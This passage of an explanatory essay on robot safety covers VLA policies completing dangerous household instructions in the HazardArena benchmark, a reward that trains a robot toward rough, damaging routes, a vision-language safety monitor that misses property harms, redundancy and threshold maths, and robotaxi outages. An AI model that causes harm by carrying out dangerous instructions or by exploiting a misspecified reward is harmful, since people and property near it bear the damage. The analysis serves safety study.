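Suppose designers train the cup robot by trial and error. It gets a reward of 1 for placing the cup within two centimetres of its target, reduced by 1% for every control step to encourage speed. A careful route of 100 steps earns 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A route of 80 steps that tilts the cup, presses on the cupboard and shoves a jar aside earns 0.99⁸⁰, or about 0.45. Training favours the rougher route because force, tilt and disturbed objects don't affect the reward. A policy trained to imitate human demonstrations may learn some of the demonstrators' care, but measuring only the cup's final position won't show whether it did.

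A robot can also cause harm by correctly following a dangerous instruction. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs simulated household scenes that need comparable movements but have different consequences. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on a tray or on a stovetop. In another, it inserts an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. The pairs help distinguish a robot that refuses to push a fork into a socket from one that is too clumsy to do it. If the robot can complete the harmless version, clumsiness is a less plausible explanation for its failure to complete the dangerous one.

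The full benchmark has 51 risky tasks, and the main experiment used ten pairs, each with a harmless and a dangerous version. Chen and colleagues trained four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of only the harmless versions, then planned 150 rollouts of each version for every policy. They also recorded whether the gripper or the object got so close to the critical spot, such as the area around a socket, that harm was imminent. The table shows the percentage of rollouts, averaged over the ten pairs.

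| Policy | Harmless task completed | Dangerous task completed | Dangerous task nearly or fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| VLA-Adapter | 25 | 22 | 44 |
| NORA | 28 | 23 | 50 |
| π0 | 36 | 33 | 61 |

The policies rank in the same order in every column. Each policy's success rate on dangerous tasks was 82% to 91% of its rate on harmless ones. As training raised a policy's success on harmless tasks, it also raised its success on dangerous ones, even though the training included no dangerous instructions.

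The last column suggests that poor execution prevented many of the remaining accidents. On the socket task, NORA completed the dangerous version in 34% of rollouts and VLA-Adapter in 36%, but NORA reached the critical area in 62% of rollouts and VLA-Adapter in 46%. An evaluator who looked only at completions would have ranked NORA as slightly safer. The column somewhat overstates the danger because it includes rollouts in which an empty gripper reached the critical area.

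In the one pair that did not fit the pattern, π0 put an egg in a microwave in 7% of rollouts and came close in 11%, compared with 18% and 35% for the harmless version. The difference could reflect some caution, but an unfamiliar combination of objects would explain it equally well.

Chen and colleagues repeated the test with π0 on a real arm, using a soft mannequin in place of a baby and an unplugged power strip. Across five types of task, with 100 attempts per instruction, the arm succeeded in 46.0% of attempts at harmless instructions and 39.6% of attempts at dangerous ones. It handed the mannequin something dangerous in 82 of 100 attempts.

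None of these policies had been shown how to refuse, so the results don't mean that VLAs can't learn to. When Chen and colleagues added an equal number of demonstrations in which the arm approached and then withdrew, the real arm completed only 2 of 500 dangerous attempts. Its success on harmless tasks stayed about the same, at 47.4%. In simulation, π0's dangerous completions fell from 33% to 4%. The remaining ones were concentrated in pairs of safe and dangerous tasks that look and sound alike, such as handing a baby a safe or an unsafe object. This suggests that the policy had partly learned to recognise the surface features of dangerous scenes.

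As a robot gets better at carrying out instructions, it has to refuse more of the dangerous ones to keep harm from rising. Suppose a policy that never refuses completes 33% of dangerous instructions, and a later version completes 95% of those it attempts. The later version has to refuse about 65% of dangerous instructions (1 − 0.33/0.95) to cause no more harm than the first.

### When a sound plan meets the physical world

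A robot can also cause harm when the instruction is harmless and the plan makes sense. In their survey *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that a significant class of failures comes from mismatches that arise when software acts through a body. In their view, neither flaws in language models nor traditional weaknesses in machinery can explain these failures alone. They propose this explanation but do not measure how many accidents it accounts for.

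One mismatch is between words and forces. "Pick up the cup and put it on the shelf" is a correct plan, but it says nothing about friction, grip or speed. Another is that the same action can have different results in different physical states. Two fingers that each press on a cup with force N can hold its mass m only if

2μN ≥ mg,

where μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and cup and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a 400-gram cup, each finger needs 3.9 newtons if μ is 0.5, as it might be when the cup is dry, and 9.8 newtons if μ is 0.2 because the cup is wet. A policy that always uses 6 newtons holds the dry cup and drops the wet one, although it sends the same command both times.

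Ma and colleagues conclude that checking an action before the robot carries it out is fundamentally insufficient. This seems too strong for the simplest cases. If the check had been designed for a wet cup, it would have required a grip of 10 newtons and prevented the drop. But that force might crush a paper cup. Because guarding against one hazard can create another, the robot still needs to sense what is happening in its grip.

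According to the survey, steps that are each safe can also add up to an unsafe result. Suppose a shelf can hold 5 kilograms and the robot keeps adding 400-gram cups. If it checks only whether the shelf can bear the next cup, every placement passes, including the thirteenth, which brings the total to 5.2 kilograms. A check on the total weight would catch this, if someone had thought to include it.

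### If the specification included safety

One could object that the specification was wrong in each of these examples. The lander's software should have been required to ignore signals from the unfolding legs, and the taxi's should have forbidden it to move with a person underneath. If a specification rules out every harmful behaviour, a robot that always meets it never causes harm. On this view, reliability does entail safety, and Leveson has shown only that flawed specifications can lead to harm.

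The entailment is true by definition, but it says nothing about whether anyone can write such a specification. Let r be the share of rollouts in which a robot meets its specification. Let a be the probability of harm in a rollout that breaks the specification, and b the probability of harm in one that meets it. Then

P(harm) = (1 − r)a + rb.

As r approaches 1, the harm rate approaches b, which is zero if the specification is complete. Suppose the cup robot has an incomplete specification and meets it in 95% of 10,000 rollouts, with a at 2% and b at 0.1%. It causes harm in about 10 of the 500 rollouts that break the specification and about 9.5 of the 9,500 that meet it. Perfect reliability would reduce the total from 19.5 to 10. A test that only counts departures from the specification would then give the robot a perfect score despite those 10 harmful rollouts.

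The reply therefore depends on getting b close to zero. A requirement that the robot never injure anyone would be enough in principle, but an engineer can't check a motor command against it without a way to predict injuries. Concrete rules, such as a tilt limit or a minimum distance from people, can be checked, but they cover only the hazards someone thought of. According to the law firm's report that Koopman cites, Cruise staff used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the taxi could have tracked the pedestrian through such a collision. People who find an event that far-fetched after it happens are unlikely to have written a requirement for it beforehand.

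Concrete rules can also forbid harmless actions, such as tilting a bottle into a wine rack. Designers could instead have a second model judge each situation, but that model may miss some kinds of harm. Chen and colleagues tested a vision-language model that could stop a policy before it did something dangerous. Averaged over seven categories of hazard, the model caught 77% of dangerous scenes and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless ones. It caught none of the scenes in which the robot would damage or lose someone's belongings. The model was instructed to judge whether the next step "could cause harm", and it rated throwing away valuables as low-risk.

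The goal of ISO 21448 is the absence of unreasonable risk, which a manufacturer can pursue without claiming that its specification is complete. Manufacturers can also add requirements as they discover hazards, as Cruise did after the accident. Adding requirements lowers b, but if a hazard is revealed only by an accident, the new requirement comes too late to protect the first victim.

How much reliability contributes to a robot's safety depends on where the robot works. An industrial arm that repeats one task behind a fence, and may move only while the gate is shut, has few ways to injure anyone. A short specification can cover most of them, so a reliable gate switch and reliable brakes provide much of the arm's safety. A household robot meets new objects, people and instructions every week, so its specification will miss more of the ways it could cause harm.

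## How safety functions trade missed hazards against needless stops

The gate switch on that fence is a safety function, a part of the system meant to prevent harm. If someone opens the gate and the arm keeps moving, the switch has failed dangerously. If the switch stops the arm while the gate is shut, nobody gets hurt, but the work halts needlessly. The cup robot has a detector that stops the arm when a person comes too close. It can likewise miss a person or stop the arm in an empty kitchen.

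IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, calls the harmless kind of failure a "safe failure". Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, quotes the standard's definition, which covers any failure that triggers the safety function needlessly or makes this more likely. The name assumes that stopping is safe, which isn't always true of a robot holding something. It could also be confused with a rollout that fails safely, so "needless stop" is clearer. Engineers usually call a needless stop a "spurious trip".

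### Why the targets count dangerous failures

ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions from level a to level e. The grade depends on the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour, according to a guide by IFA (2017), a German occupational safety institute. Level b allows 3 to 10 dangerous failures per million hours and level d allows 0.1 to 1, according to a chart on the website Certifico.

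*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots. The 2011 edition required level d for all robots. The 2025 edition accepts level b for an arm that weighs no more than 10 kilograms, pushes with no more than 50 newtons and moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second. Such an arm can do less damage when its safety function fails. The standard excludes consumer products for the home, so it would not cover the cup robot, but its levels are useful for comparison.

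Even level d allows a fair number of failures across a large fleet. If 10,000 robots each work 2,000 hours a year at the limit of one dangerous failure per million hours, about 20 of their safety functions fail dangerously every year. Most of these failures will probably injure nobody, because an injury also requires someone to be in the robot's way before anyone finds the fault.

How long a fault stays hidden therefore matters as much as how often it occurs. People notice a needless stop at once, but they may not notice a dead detector until they need it. If hidden faults arise at a rate λ and technicians test the function every T hours, the function is out of order for an average share of the time equal to

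λT/2,

provided λT is small. The 2 is there because a fault arises, on average, halfway between two tests. With one hidden fault per 100,000 hours and a test every 2,000 hours, the function is unavailable 1% of the time. If the robot tests itself every eight hours and the test finds every such fault, this falls to 0.004% with exactly the same hardware.

Needless stops get less attention than missed hazards. IEC 61511, a related standard for process plants, requires designers to specify a maximum rate of needless stops for each safety function. But Ye points out that neither standard gives a formula for calculating that rate, and that safety engineers often ignore the requirement.

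### Two or three channels

A designer who doesn't trust one detector can add another. Engineers call each detector, with its own wiring and logic, a channel. Suppose the channels fail independently, and each has a 1% chance of missing a person in the way and a 1% chance of raising a false alarm during a delivery when nobody is near.

Two independent channels might each miss a person 1% of the time and raise a false alarm 1% of the time. If either channel can stop the robot, it misses a person only when both fail, so the miss rate falls a hundredfold to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. But a false alarm from either channel also stops the robot, so the rate of needless stops nearly doubles to 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. If both channels must agree before the robot stops, the miss rate is 1.99% and the rate of needless stops is 0.01%.

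A third channel avoids this choice. If any two of three can stop the robot, the chance of either kind of failure is

3 × 0.01² − 2 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%.

Engineers write the three designs as 1oo2, 2oo2 and 2oo3. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) explains that the first number is how many devices must call for a stop, and the second is how many there are. Ye gives the general rule that if M of N channels must call for a stop, it takes M false alarms to stop the robot needlessly and N − M + 1 missed detections to leave a person unprotected. For 2oo3, both numbers are two, so the two kinds of failure are equally likely here.

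### Failures with a shared cause

These figures depend on the channels failing independently, and they often don't. Steam from a kettle can fog both of the cup robot's cameras at once. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts. In the usual model, a fraction β of each channel's failures strikes all the channels together and the rest occur independently. If p is the chance that one channel misses a person, the chance that both do is

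βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p at 1% and β at 5%, this is 0.05% + 0.009%, or about 0.06%, which is six times the figure for independent channels. Adding more channels can't bring it below 0.05%, because the shared failures would disable those too. The table gives all results in per cent.

| Design | Missed person, independent failures | Needless stop, independent failures | Missed person, 5% shared | Needless stop, 5% shared |
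|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Either of two can stop the robot | 0.01 | 1.99 | 0.06 | 1.94 |
| Both must agree | 1.99 | 0.01 | 1.94 | 0.06 |
| Any two of three can stop the robot | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Shared causes slightly reduce needless stops when either channel can stop the robot, because two simultaneous false alarms cause only one stop. The consultancy exida notes that shared causes make needless stops more frequent when both channels must agree to stop the robot.

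A β of 5% may be optimistic. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggest values of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in an earlier industry handbook. At 15%, their value for fire and gas detectors, the design in which either channel can stop the robot would miss a person 0.16% of the time. Shared failures varied widely between installations, and some sites had none for certain types of equipment, so these values are at best a rough guide for robots.

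ISO 13849 uses a checklist to address shared causes of failure. According to IFA, a design that relies on self-tests or a second channel must score at least 65 out of 100 points for countermeasures against causes such as dirt, overheating and short circuits.

Two learned detectors can also share a gap in their training data. If both learned mainly from images of standing adults, both may miss a toddler crawling behind a chair, even if they have separate cameras, cables and computers. Suppose each detector misses a person 1% of the time, and 30% of those misses are shared. The pair then misses a person about 0.3% of the time, compared with 0.01% if the detectors' misses were independent.

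An engineer can estimate how often both detectors miss the same person by running them on the same 10,000 scenes, each with one person in it. If each detector misses 100 people and the misses are independent, both should miss the same person in about one scene. If both miss the same person in 30 scenes, the second detector detects only 70 of the 100 people that the first one misses. The estimate depends on which scenes are tested, so a test set without crawling toddlers won't reveal that both detectors miss them.

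The hourly targets don't settle this either, because they describe random hardware failures. IFA distinguishes these from faults present in the design from the start, such as software errors, which the standard addresses with separate measures. A detector that misses crawling toddlers because of its training will miss them even on perfect hardware, so a stop function could have a hardware failure rate well within level d and still fail to protect them.

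Pairing the camera with a different kind of sensor, such as a laser scanner or a pressure-sensitive skin, removes the training data as a shared cause of failure. However, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that redundant parts can still fail together if they depend on the same software, communication, calibration or power supply.

### Where to set the threshold

The same trade occurs within a single detector. Suppose the cup robot's detector scores each camera image for how strongly it suggests that a person is nearby, and the robot stops when the score exceeds a threshold. If the robot checks ten times a second, it makes 36,000 checks an hour, so even a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 images would cause 3.6 needless stops an hour.

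Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but the detector then misses more people. Suppose the detector's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 when the kitchen is empty and 6 when a person is near. An improved detector separates the two cases more clearly, with a mean of 7 when a person is near.

| Detector | Threshold | Needless stops per hour | Chance of missing a person in one check |
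|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.72 | 3.6 | 1.1% |
| Original | 4.50 | 0.12 | 6.7% |
| Improved | 4.50 | 0.12 | 0.6% |

With the higher threshold, the original detector stops the robot needlessly about once per eight-hour day, but it misses people six times as often as with the lower one. The improved detector has fewer misses and fewer needless stops than the original had at the lower threshold. Better perception can reduce both kinds of error, while moving the threshold only trades one for the other. Designers face the same tradeoff when they set the threshold for a module that checks a learned policy's actions.

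The robot could also wait for two alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, it would then stop needlessly about once in 2,800 hours. But a coat on a hook that resembles a person in one image will probably resemble one in the next, so the improvement would be much smaller. Waiting for the second image also takes a tenth of a second, during which a person walking at 1.6 metres per second comes 16 centimetres closer.

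### How close a robot may work to people

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, converts such delays into a protective separation distance, the shortest distance it permits between a person and any hazardous moving part of the robot. Factory robots often work with three zones, which *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes as green, yellow and red. The robot runs at full speed while people are in the green zone, slows when someone enters the yellow zone and stops when someone enters the red zone. The separation distance determines how large the zones must be.

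The formula adds up everything that can shrink the gap before the robot comes to a standstill:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, v_r is the robot's speed towards the person, T_r is the time before the robot starts to brake and T_s is the time it takes to brake. If nothing measures the person's speed, the specification sets v_h to 1.6 metres per second.

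The table applies the formula to an arm that moves at 1 metre per second and brakes evenly to a standstill in 0.3 seconds. The arm starts to brake 0.1 seconds after a person comes too close if it has a fast sensor, or 0.5 seconds after if it has a slow one. Everything else is the same, and the distances are in metres.

| Term | What it covers | Fast sensor | Slow sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| v_h(T_r + T_s) | The person's approach while the robot reacts and brakes | 0.64 | 1.28 |
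| v_r T_r | The robot's movement before it starts to brake | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| S_s | The robot's movement while it brakes | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C | How far a hand or arm can enter the sensor's field before detection | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's measured position | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| S | Total | 1.05 | 2.09 |

Both arrangements give the same protection, because the robot stops before a person walking towards it can touch a moving part. But the robot with the slow sensor needs twice the distance, or about four times the floor area if people can approach from all sides. Every tenth of a second of delay adds 26 centimetres to the distance. If the robot with the slow sensor had to work 1.05 metres from people, it could move at only about 9 centimetres per second. A faster sensor lets the robot do more work at the same level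 of safety.

Very short distances in published examples are worth checking. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.236 metres for a UR10e, a common collaborative arm, moving at 5 metres per second, before adding the terms that depend on the sensor. The calculation assumes that the arm stops in 0.1 seconds and travels only 5 centimetres while braking. An arm slowing evenly from 5 metres per second would travel 25 centimetres in 0.1 seconds, which raises the result to 0.44 metres.

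Needless stops depend on what the sensor measures as well as on its speed. A light curtain, a row of beams around the robot's workspace, detects only that someone has crossed it, so the robot must stop even if the person stays at the far edge. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods that track the person continuously and calculate everywhere the person and the robot could reach before the robot stops. With these methods, a robot can keep working with someone about 0.2 metres away.

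In a home, the assumed walking speed may be too low. A child running at 3 metres per second would increase the distance for the fast sensor from 1.05 to 1.61 metres. The formula also protects only people the sensor detects.

### What stops and speed limits cost

In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) studied needless stops in two working factory cells. In each cell, a laser scanner stopped the robot when anyone entered a protective field around it. Making the field smaller reduces the stops caused by people who are only walking past, but the robot then has to move more slowly or brake harder.

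The best field size can lie between the extremes. Suppose each stop takes up 20 seconds. With a large field and 12 stops an hour, the robot loses 6.7% of its working time. With a small field and 2 stops an hour, it loses 1.1% to stops, but if it also has to run 10% slower, the total loss is about 11%. With a medium field, 5 stops an hour and a 2% lower speed, it loses about 5%.

To find the best scanner field for a real cell, Bajrami and colleagues used a camera to record where people walked over several shifts. They replayed the recorded paths against each field size that the safety rules allowed, counted the stops each would have caused, and weighed the stops against the lost speed. The camera system only recommended a field for a safety engineer to review and had no control over the robot. If it misjudged where people walked, the recommended field might be inefficient, but the scanner's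 protection stayed in place.

In one cell, the method reduced the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres while still meeting the separation requirement. Productivity rose by 9% on average across the two cells. This is indirect evidence that the old fields caused needless stops, because Bajrami and colleagues don't report stop counts from before and after the change. They call the results indicative, and two cells are too few for a general estimate.

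A robot may save more time by adjusting its safety zone as it moves. Bajrami and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Scalera and colleagues in which this cut total task time by up to 60.8% compared with a fixed zone under ISO/TS 15066. That study used one arm and ideal information about the person's position, so savings in a factory would probably be smaller. Bajrami and colleagues also cite a survey in which 75% of German companies that install robot systems said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve.

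Despite a 9% gain, Bajrami and colleagues could not recruit any test customers beyond the first two companies. Even those two were reluctant to change a safety design that had already passed its acceptance tests, because any change requires a new risk assessment.

### When people switch the safeguard off

Needless stops waste time, and Ye argues that frequent ones also reduce safety, because operators lose trust in the safety function and bypass it. Each restart also gives people another chance to make a mistake. Ye does not measure this effect on safety.

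A survey of German workplaces between 2020 and 2022 gives some support. *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, from Germany's statutory accident insurance body (DGUV), reports answers from 839 people, most of them workplace safety professionals. On average, they estimated that people had defeated the safeguards on 27.2% of machines, and on 10% permanently. People usually did so because a safeguard slowed or obstructed the work. Respondents most often named fault-finding, set-up and repair as the tasks involved, when workers need to see the machine move. About a quarter said that a defeated safeguard had already caused an accident at a company they worked for or supervised.

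These are experts' estimates, not inspection counts, and they varied widely. The survey covered machinery in general and had no question about how often each safeguard had stopped a machine needlessly. However, only 14.9% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeat protective devices such as light barriers, compared with 45.4% for movable guards such as interlocked doors. Light barriers resemble a robot's person detector more closely than doors do, and DGUV notes that workers generally find light barriers and similar devices less of a hindrance. The survey supports the view that people defeat safeguards that get in their way, but it can't show how many needless stops they will tolerate before doing so.

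A more sensitive detector can lose its safety advantage if people switch it off even briefly. If channels fail independently, the cup robot misses a person 0.01% of the time when either of two channels can stop it, and 0.03% when two of three must agree. The two-channel design misses a person a third as often, but it also stops needlessly in 1.99% of deliveries. If those stops lead the household to switch it off more than 0.02% of the time, or about one hour in 5,000, it protects people less well than a three-channel design that stays on.

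## When stopping is not the safe action

The comparison between two and three channels assumed that a stopped robot harms nobody. That assumption is reasonable for an arm behind a fence, but not for a robot that has to balance, a robot holding something heavy over someone, or a driverless car in the middle lane of a fast road.

### Why cutting the power usually works

Most machines move only while something drives them. If a conveyor belt loses power, friction brings it to rest, and nothing has to work afterwards to keep it there. An industrial arm without power would sag under its own weight, so many arms have spring-loaded brakes that electricity holds open and that close when the power fails. Engineers call such a design fail-safe because a failure leaves the machine in a safe state.

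Whether a state is safe can depend on what the machine is doing. If the cup robot loses power, its wheels and arm may stay still while its gripper goes slack and drops the tea. A spring that closes the gripper would prevent the drop, but it would also trap a child's finger caught in it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* concludes that no single response is safe for every robot, since an immediate stop can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or touching someone.

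A fail-operational machine keeps working after a fault, usually because a backup takes over. Airliners need this because they can't stop in mid-air. In degraded operation, a machine keeps only part of its function. For example, a robot that carries cups might drive slowly and stop carrying hot drinks when one of its cameras fogs up.

| Machine | If the power goes at once | What has to keep working, and for how long |
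|---|---|---|
| Fenced arm with spring brakes | It stays where it is. | Nothing |
| Cup robot with a full cup | The gripper may drop the cup. | The arm and gripper, until the cup is on a surface |
| Balancing humanoid | It falls. | The legs and balance control, until it is sitting or lying down |
| Robotaxi in traffic | It blocks the lane. | Perception, steering and brakes, until it is out of the way |

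The last three machines must keep some functions running to be safe. This reduces the conflict between reliability and safety, because a humanoid needs dependable legs both to finish its work and to stop without hurting anyone. It also makes needless stops more serious. A person detector that raises 3.6 false alarms an hour is a nuisance on a wheeled robot, but if each alarm cut the power to a humanoid, the robot would fall 3.6 times an hour.

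### Robots that fall over

Suppose a humanoid 1.6 metres tall, with a mass of 60 kilograms, loses power while leaning 5 degrees forward. If it falls like a uniform rod of length L that pivots at the feet, it hits the floor about 1.2 seconds later. Its potential energy, mgL/2, turns into rotation, so its head lands at

√(3gL) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.6) ≈ 6.9 metres per second,

or about 25 kilometres per hour. A real humanoid's knees would probably buckle, which would change the fall, but anyone within about a body length could still be in its way. That may include the person who pressed the stop button.

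A gentler method is for the robot to sit down before its power is cut. If it lowers its centre of mass from 80 centimetres to 30, the energy a fall would release drops from 471 to 177 joules. At half a metre per second, sitting down takes one second, and the leg motors, joint sensors and balance control must all work for that second even though something else has just failed.

A backup power supply and controller can cover many of these failures, and they only have to work briefly. If the backup has a failure rate of 0.001 per hour, the chance that it fails during one second of use is about 1 in 3.6 million. It is much more likely to have failed earlier without being noticed. Even if the robot tests the backup every eight hours, the backup would already have failed in about 1 emergency in 250. A backup can't help if a leg motor has jammed. The robot may then only be able to bend its other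 joints and fall away from people.

Existing standards give designers little guidance on this. Most are written for robots that are fixed in place or stay upright without active control, according to IEEE (2025), the engineers' professional body. BSI, the British standards organisation, notes that the standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks do not address self-balancing machines.

ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*). In June 2026 the responsible committee was still reviewing a draft. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, expects publication around May 2028 and named falls after a power loss as one of the new hazards to consider, according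 to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. Novanta, a company in the working group, describes the aim as defining safety outcomes and letting manufacturers decide how to achieve them (*How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*). The standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover humanoids used in homes.

### Choosing where to stop

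A machine that can't continue has to choose a minimal risk condition, or stable stop, and reach it safely. Suppose a robotaxi's main sensor fails on a city street. The taxi first has to detect the fault and work out what it can still do. It might be able to steer and brake but detect objects only within 30 metres. Its remaining abilities determine where it can still stop, such as in its own lane, at the kerb or in a car park two streets away.

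The taxi then compares the risk of getting to each stop and waiting there. It heads for the best one, keeps checking that it can still get there, and switches to another if it can't. After stopping, it has to warn other drivers, call for help and stay put until it is safe to move. Driving to a stop can be more dangerous than staying in the lane, as it was for the Cruise taxi.

For small probabilities, the chance of a crash is roughly

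M + ht,

where M is the chance of a crash on the way to the stop, h is the chance of one per minute of standing there, and t is the number of minutes until help arrives. Suppose waiting in the lane adds 10 crashes per million stops for every minute. Pulling over to the kerb with a damaged sensor causes 20 per million on the way, but only 0.1 per minute after that. The table shows the expected crashes per million stops.

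| Time until help arrives | Wait in the lane | Pull over to the kerb |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1.7 | 20 |
| 2 minutes | 20 | 20 |
| 20 minutes | 200 | 22 |

If remote staff answer within seconds, the taxi should wait in its lane. If they take twenty minutes, waiting is about nine times as dangerous as pulling over. A slow reply can therefore make a taxi programmed to wait in its lane much more dangerous, even though the taxi is working perfectly.

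Some experts would not call a pause in a live lane a minimal risk condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith says he has spent four years urging the committee behind SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, to set minimum requirements for that condition. He argues that a vehicle that stops in traffic to await remote help, where a human driver would not stop that way, arguably belongs in level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, rather than level 4, where the system handles its own fallback. He adds that the term may soon change to "mitigated risk condition", which would describe many stops more accurately but would also make poor ones easier to accept.

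### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking. Others stopped in the middle of junctions, and drivers had to swerve around them.

Waymo (2026) explained the cause in a filing to California's utilities commission. Its taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go, then wait for the answer. This caused no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. The company suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

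Long delays can build up when requests arrive only slightly faster than remote workers can answer them. Suppose ten workers each need 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 20 a minute. If 25 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 taxis are waiting, and a new request waits seven and a half minutes before a worker starts on it. Smith also noticed that some stalled taxis were blocking others, so answering requests in the order they arrive might not clear a junction.

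The filing reports that 829 taxis operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. The taxi eventually drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most of them could evidently handle a dark junction most of the time.

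SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, summarised a public hearing on the outage in March 2026. It counted at least 63 taxis that someone had to retrieve by hand, which matches the remaining 4% in Waymo's filing. At least three taxis hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The authority also states that more than 1,500 taxis stalled, but that figure seems to count stops rather than vehicles.

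The two accounts differ mainly in their conclusions. Waymo told the commission that the outage raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's rulemaking should address. That is hard to accept when an ambulance waited 40 minutes, even if nobody has shown that a patient was harmed. At the hearing, the company declined to disclose how long disabled taxis had obstructed traffic or how many taxis it had per remote worker. Both figures would help in judging the danger.

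Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests, and it can now mark a blackout area so that taxis there request confirmation less often. This should reduce the backlog, but taxis will also cross more dark junctions without a human check, so the company should measure collisions at those junctions as well as stalls.

Koopman and Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, want extra permit requirements for large fleets. *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Roy, 2025) quotes Koopman's warning that an earthquake "would have been a problem". An earthquake could cut both power and the phone network when ambulances most need clear streets.

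### Later cases

More than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes passengers on an elevated ring road who were afraid to get out because traffic was passing on both sides. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local media reports that some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries.

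The cause of the stops remains uncertain. A column on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes them to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" rule to halt on the spot. It also mentions several rear-end collisions. But FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Baidu had still not published a cause by September, after service had partly restarted in the suburbs.

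If the column is right, the Wuhan taxis had a fail-safe response to a lost connection when they needed a fail-operational one. The column adds that a draft Chinese standard would require a fail-operational response, in which the vehicle uses its own systems to respond reasonably when communication is unstable or remote help fails.

Some Waymo taxis have also stalled because they ran out of charge, blocking traffic in San Francisco around the Fourth of July (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). A taxi needs enough charge to reach a safe stop, so it should start looking for one long before its battery is empty.

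On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after taxis got stuck on flooded streets. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) notes that the company had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May because one had driven into a flooded road in San Antonio. It isn't known whether the software update after the recall contributed to the November stalls. Driving into deep water endangers passengers, but stopping at every large puddle blocks the street. To avoid both problems, a taxi needs to judge the water's depth or turn round before reaching it.

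### Crashes avoided and streets blocked

Despite these incidents, Waymo's overall crash record is good. Through June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in its operating areas.

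The second percentage is based on about 3 serious crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. Accounting only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 85% to 99%. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports a smaller reduction from an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. In Austin, however, the taxis had a higher rate than human drivers. The two results are compatible because the institute also counted less severe crashes and studied an earlier period.

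To match police data, Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched its taxi. The commission's stop count includes any stop of at least two minutes in which a vehicle needs outside help to proceed, whatever the consequences. Some harms therefore appear in only one of the counts, and others don't appear in a useful form in either.

| Event | In the crash comparison? | In the stop count? |
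|---|---|---|
| A car hits a taxi that has been stalled for five minutes and injures someone. | Yes | Yes, but only as a stop |
| Two other cars collide while swerving around that taxi. | No | Yes, but only as a stop |
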